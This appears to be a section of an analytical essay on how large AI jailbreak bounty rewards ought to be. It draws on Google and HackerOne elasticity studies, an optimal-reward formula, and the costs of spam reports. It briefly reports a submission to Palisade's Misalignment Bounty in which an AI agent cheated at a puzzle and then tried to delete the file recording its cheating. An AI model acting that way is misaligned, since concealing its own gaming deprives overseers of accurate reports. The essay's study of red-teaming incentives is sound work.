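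| Type of bug | Bugs a month, before → after | Average payment, before → after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09–0.45) |
| Tier 0 targets | 0.33 → 3.33 | $7,417 → $16,626 | 7.24 (2.20–32.44) |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.50 → 5.66 | $5,064 → $11,567 | 2.16 (0.70–9.00) |

The number of bugs rose by 37%, but the average payment rose by 177%, so the overall elasticity was only about 0.2. The response was far stronger for Tier 0 targets and for exceptionally good reports. But the Tier 0 figure is based on only about six bugs in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it. Google rewrote the categories in its reward table at the same time, so some of the Tier 0 increase might come from how staff sorted the bugs.

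Google's reviewers rate the severity of each attack separately from its target. For bugs rated high or critical, the elasticity was only 0.26. The larger rewards seem to have drawn researchers to more important targets and encouraged better reports, but there is much less evidence that they brought in more severe kinds of attack. In a jailbreak bounty, the company has already chosen the target and the test, so a larger reward can't redirect participants from a trivial part of the programme to an important one, although it might draw specialists away from other work.

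It is also unclear how much of the overall rise the rewards caused. Wang and colleagues found a sudden change around July 2024 for Tier 0 bugs, but only weak evidence of one for all bugs together. When they left out bugs in Google's cloud products, which got their own bounty programme that October, the overall rise disappeared but the rise in high-value bugs remained. In the two comparison programmes, the number of bugs rose by 11%, which could be due to chance. The average payment in those programmes rose by 76% even though the posted rewards hadn't changed, which shows how much average payments depend on which bugs people happen to find.

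### Who responded

Researchers who had already reported bugs to Google were a main source of the additional high-value reports. The number of newcomers didn't rise noticeably, but a few of them were extremely productive. Wang and colleagues think this reflects two kinds of bug finder. Some people come across a flaw while using a product and need only enough money to make reporting it worthwhile. Professionals earn much of their income from bounties and will work on harder targets or switch companies for better pay.

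OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological programmes probably admit a larger share of professionals than a public bounty attracts, so their participants may respond more to larger rewards than the average bug hunter does. But if Google's new top bug hunters came from other companies' programmes, those programmes lost some of what Google gained. Only two leading developers pay for biological jailbreaks, and few people have the right skills. If OpenAI raised its reward and only attracted specialists who would otherwise have tested Claude, the public would gain much less than OpenAI did.

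The effect may also fade. Tier 0 bugs and exceptional reports tapered off later in 2025, possibly because researchers had found the easier bugs in the first months, so part of the early surge might not recur.

### The HackerOne estimate

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, studied more than 50,000 valid reports to companies that ran bounties through HackerOne between August 2014 and January 2020. They estimated how the number of reports a programme received each month varied with its average bounty, allowing for the programme's age, how quickly it resolved reports and other differences.

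In their main results, a 1% higher bounty went with up to 0.0079 more valid reports a month. The median programme received four reports a month, so the elasticity was:

0.0079 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.002, or 0.2% more reports for 1% more money

At that rate, a typical programme that doubled its bounty would get about one more report every two months. Sridhar and Ng put the elasticity at 0.1 to 0.2 and concluded that money isn't the main motive for most hackers, who may also want to gain experience, build a reputation or help. Ng worked for HackerOne, which benefits if companies believe that even a cheap bounty programme is worth running.

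This is close to what Google saw for all bugs together, but very different from its results for high-value bugs. There are several likely reasons for the difference. The typical HackerOne programme paid an average of $367 a report, so the estimate mostly reflects small flaws. Sridhar and Ng also couldn't control for severity. Severe flaws earn more but take longer to find, so a month with high average payments may also have few reports, which makes hackers look less responsive to money than they are. Sridhar and Ng think their figure is probably too low for this reason. HackerOne's programme managers told them that newcomers care least about the amount and that the best hackers care more.

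A universal jailbreak takes a specialist days or weeks to find, so it is more like Google's high-value bugs than a $367 flaw. But neither study shows what happens when a reward rises from $50,000 to $1 million. Even after Google's increase, the average payment for a Tier 0 bug was less than half of Anthropic's maximum for a jailbreak.

### The best reward when there is only one buyer

Finders differ in how much they must be paid to make the work worthwhile, so a higher reward brings in people who would otherwise have stayed away. How much the company should pay to attract them depends on what their reports are worth. Defenders of flat rewards argue that a finder with no other buyer will accept much less than her report is worth, but that is true of a single finder when the company knows how much she needs to be paid, not of many finders who need different amounts.

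Suppose each report is worth V to the company, the reward is R, and the elasticity is a constant, e. The number of reports is then k × Rᵉ, where k reflects how easy jailbreaks are to find. The company wants to maximise its total gain:

k × Rᵉ × (V − R)

Raising the reward by 1% brings e% more reports, each of which gains the company V − R. It also adds 1% of R to the cost of every report the company was already getting. The company should stop raising the reward when the two effects are equal:

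e × (V − R) = R, so R = V × e ÷ (1 + e)

If a report is worth $1 million and the elasticity is 0.2, the best reward is about $167,000. With an elasticity of 1, it is $500,000. This calculation doesn't include competing buyers such as brokers or terrorists, so the harm a report prevents can affect the best reward even if nobody else wants to buy the jailbreak.

Google's published elasticities need a small adjustment before they go into the formula. They divide one percentage change by another, which isn't accurate for changes this large if the elasticity is constant. The right calculation uses logarithms. For all bugs it gives:

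log(48.33 ÷ 35.38) ÷ log(4,175 ÷ 1,507) ≈ 0.3

The same adjustment gives about 1.6 for exceptional reports and 2.9 for Tier 0 bugs. The table's last column shows how much a report would have to be worth to a company for OpenAI's current reward to be the best one.

| Elasticity | Basis | Best reward if V is $1 million | V at which $50,000 is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Top of the HackerOne range | $167,000 | $300,000 |
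| 0.3 | All Google bugs | $231,000 | $217,000 |
| 1 | Illustration | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| 1.6 | Exceptional Google reports | $615,000 | $81,000 |
| 2.9 | Google's Tier 0 bugs | $744,000 | $67,000 |

Both critics and defenders can use this result. With an elasticity of 0.2, a company that raised its reward from $50,000 to $167,000 would get only 27% more reports, and its total gain would rise by about 12%, so underpaying would be a small mistake. With an elasticity of 1, raising the reward from $50,000 to $500,000 would bring ten times as many reports and more than five times the gain. The case for a much larger reward therefore depends on finders responding strongly as well as on the harm being large.

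The formula also gives a much lower reward when a company ignores harm to outsiders. In the earlier example, a flaw would cost the company $200,000 and other people $5 million. With an elasticity of 0.2, the company's best reward is about $33,000 if it counts only its own loss, and about $833,000 if it counts only the $5 million. The first figure is close to what Anthropic offers, but the inputs are invented, so the match is not evidence of how Anthropic chose its reward.

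### Where the formula fails

The best reward is a fixed fraction of V, so any uncertainty about V creates proportional uncertainty about the reward. The two illustrations in the previous section put the value of a report at $1,000 and $9 billion. With an elasticity of 0.2, the best reward would be $167 in the first case and $1.5 billion in the second. The formula gives good reason to think that harm matters, but V is too uncertain for Anthropic to use the formula to set a published reward.

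It also assumes that every report is worth the same amount. But when more people search, more of them find the same thing. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites a study of a bounty platform during the COVID-19 pandemic, when an influx of researchers produced a disproportionate rise in duplicates. A second report of the same jailbreak is worth little to the company, so the value of an extra report falls as the number of reports rises, and duplicates also discourage finders.

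In OpenAI's rounds up to April 2026, only the first person to succeed could win the full amount. A larger prize would have made it more likely that somebody won, and sooner, but once a win was almost certain, raising the prize further would only have brought it sooner. But OpenAI would have had to pay the higher amount only once, so a large increase would have been less expensive than for Anthropic, which pays for each novel jailbreak.

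The number of participants also limits the response to larger rewards. If a company admits 30 people and all of them already search for as many hours as they can, a larger reward adds nothing until the company admits more people. Inviting another 30 qualified people might do more than doubling the prize.

Finally, elasticity probably varies with the size of the reward. The researcher in the earlier example needed a prize of $37,500 to break even, so raising the reward from $35,000 to $38,000, an increase of less than 9%, would lead her to take part. Raising it again to $60,000 might not change what she does. If many specialists have similar costs, reports would rise sharply around one level of reward and hardly at all above it. A company could look for that level by raising its reward in steps and counting serious attempts as well as successes, since successes alone are too rare to show a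 pattern.

### What AI bounties have brought in

Results from AI bounties so far give little evidence of how finders respond to pay. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks. Quinn reported that it paid two rewards, averaging $500, within days of its launch. In June 2026, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* counted six rewards, with an average of $250 over the latest three months. Since $250 is the programme's minimum payment, every reward in that average must have been $250.

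The post's author thought the most likely explanation was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. The author also suggested that too few people knew about the programme, or that OpenAI was interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. One rule does set a high bar by requiring attacks that hijack an agent to work at least half the time. The post dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it on 25 March 2026. The six rewards may therefore reflect about three months of reports instead of a year, which would make a slow start less surprising.

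These payments are far below the advertised maximum of $7,500. Quinn also found that recent payments in OpenAI's conventional security bounty averaged about $591, when the maximum was $100,000. Someone deciding whether to spend a month searching will care about the likely payment, so a company could raise its advertised maximum without changing many people's decisions.

Small rewards can still attract plenty of submissions. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, asked the public for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025), in *Misalignment Bounty*, report that it received 295 submissions in five weeks and rewarded nine. The top prize of $1,000 went to an example in which an agent cheated at a puzzle and then tried to delete the file that recorded its cheating. Three others earned $500 and five earned $250:

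$1,000 + (3 × $500) + (5 × $250) = $3,750

That is about $417 for each winning example, not counting the work of judging. Palisade had entrants package each example so that its staff could rerun it, and used a language model to screen the results before people reviewed them. But only 3% of submissions won, and the judges wanted examples that were novel and likely to spread online as well as technically sound. Finding such an example also takes much less specialised skill than beating a biological classifier. The bounty therefore shows that a few thousand dollars can interest a lot of people, but not that it would interest people with the skills to beat such a classifier.

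The published results of Anthropic's biological bounties don't show whether larger rewards bring more or better reports. Cunningham and colleagues changed both the safeguards and the payment rules between rounds, so nobody can isolate the effect of the money. Anthropic added cash prizes to its February 2025 challenge after it had begun, but the winners might have succeeded without the prizes after a few more days' work. A cleaner test would be to offer randomly chosen groups of vetted researchers different rewards for attacking the same system. Because so few attacks succeed, the company would probably have to compare how many people took part and how long they worked instead of counting successes.

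### The cost of more reports

A larger reward also attracts people who have nothing useful to report. Sridhar and Ng write that public programmes attract 3.5 times as many hackers as private ones but at least ten times as many invalid reports. AI has made the problem worse, because a language model needs only seconds to write a plausible report of a flaw that doesn't exist, and a person may need hours to rule it out.

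According to Oyama and colleagues, the bounty platform Bugcrowd reported that its queue grew 334% in three weeks. The volunteers behind curl, a free program that much other software uses to transfer data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. Months earlier, their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had acknowledged that even a smaller reward would put off some highly skilled researchers.

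Many platforms have kept their rewards and made it harder to submit a report. Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until they have earned a payment. Cantina takes a deposit with each submission. It keeps the deposit if the report is spam and returns it if the report is honest but wrong. GitHub requires a working demonstration. The bounty for Node.js, a tool for running web software, stopped accepting reports from researchers with no track record on HackerOne.

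Oyama and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out when such rules help the company that receives the reports. In the model, expert researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. Researchers take part only if the reward they expect makes up for the effort of meeting the rules. Attackers never use the platform, so the rules don't affect them. Stricter rules therefore reduce what the company spends on checking reports but leave more flaws for attackers to find first.

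In the main example, stricter rules cut the number of experts from about 26 to nine. The company's total costs rise by 9% if checking reports costs nothing and fall by 16% if checking is very expensive. The more damage a successful attack does, the more expensive checking must be before the rules save the company money. Raising the damage from 30 units to 100 roughly quadruples the break-even cost of checking. If the company can adjust its reward, it never benefits from stricter rules in the main example, because it could discourage reports just as well by paying less.

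A real company can't rely on the model to choose its rules, because the model's numbers are illustrative and it leaves out worthless reports, which the rules are mainly meant to prevent. It also assumes that attackers and researchers look for the same flaws, which may not be true. However, Oyama and colleagues derive a simple test that a company could apply. A rule has definitely helped if it saved more money than the number of genuine severe reports it deterred multiplied by the loss from an attack on each flaw. If a deposit saved $200,000 a year and deterred one such report, it would pass only if an attack using that flaw would cause less than $200,000 in losses. A rule that fails the test may still have helped, since an attacker wouldn't necessarily have found the same flaw.

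For biological jailbreaks, this suggests making it easy for qualified people to take part. A single lost report could matter a great deal, and a company can easily check a jailbreak by running it against the test questions. Applications and NDAs already discourage some participants, and a deposit would add to the burden. But the model doesn't include the benefit of vetting applicants to keep out someone planning an attack.

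### Whether cheap AI tools should change the reward

If AI tools make jailbreaks much easier to find, a reward based on effort should fall. Under the single-buyer formula, easier searching raises k, the number of reports a company gets at any given reward, but the best reward doesn't depend on k. The company would get more reports and have no reason to change the reward unless V or e also changed.

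Automated search tools could change both V and the elasticity. V would rise if attackers used the same tools, and fall if the tools found dozens of equally good jailbreaks. The elasticity could also rise or fall. A professional who can search ten systems at once may respond more to a high reward, while many amateurs who let a tool run overnight would submit reports for almost any sum.

Bad reports also reduce what a good one is worth. If c is the cost of checking all the reports that arrive for each valid one, the best reward becomes:

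(V − c) × e ÷ (1 + e)

Suppose 200 worthless reports arrive with every good one and each costs $100 to check, so c is $20,000. If a good report is worth $1 million and the elasticity is 0.2, the checking cost lowers the best reward only from $167,000 to $163,000. But if a good report is worth $15,000 to a volunteer project, the project would lose money even if it paid no reward. It may therefore make sense for a project like curl to end its bounty and for an AI company to keep paying well for biological jailbreaks. A higher reward would probably also attract more worthless reports, which is a reason to improve the filters first.

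Companies can also run the tools themselves. If an automated search costing $2,000 would find a jailbreak within a day, a company has little reason to pay an outsider $50,000 for it, and should instead pay for what its own tools miss. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which summarises research with economists and policy researchers from MIT and Harvard, concludes that rewarding tools and techniques for finding flaws is a more efficient way for defenders to use up attackers' supply of zero-days. A company could apply this by paying for a tool that finds a family of jailbreaks, not just for individual jailbreaks.

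Cheap tools are therefore a reason to pay less for the flaws they can find and to keep or raise the reward for those they can't. Google moved in this direction in 2026, when it narrowed its open-source bounty and raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million. Similarly, an AI company could run every known automated attack before opening a bounty round and exclude the jailbreaks those attacks found. The remaining jailbreaks would be harder to find, so a reward that was generous for the easier ones might be too low.
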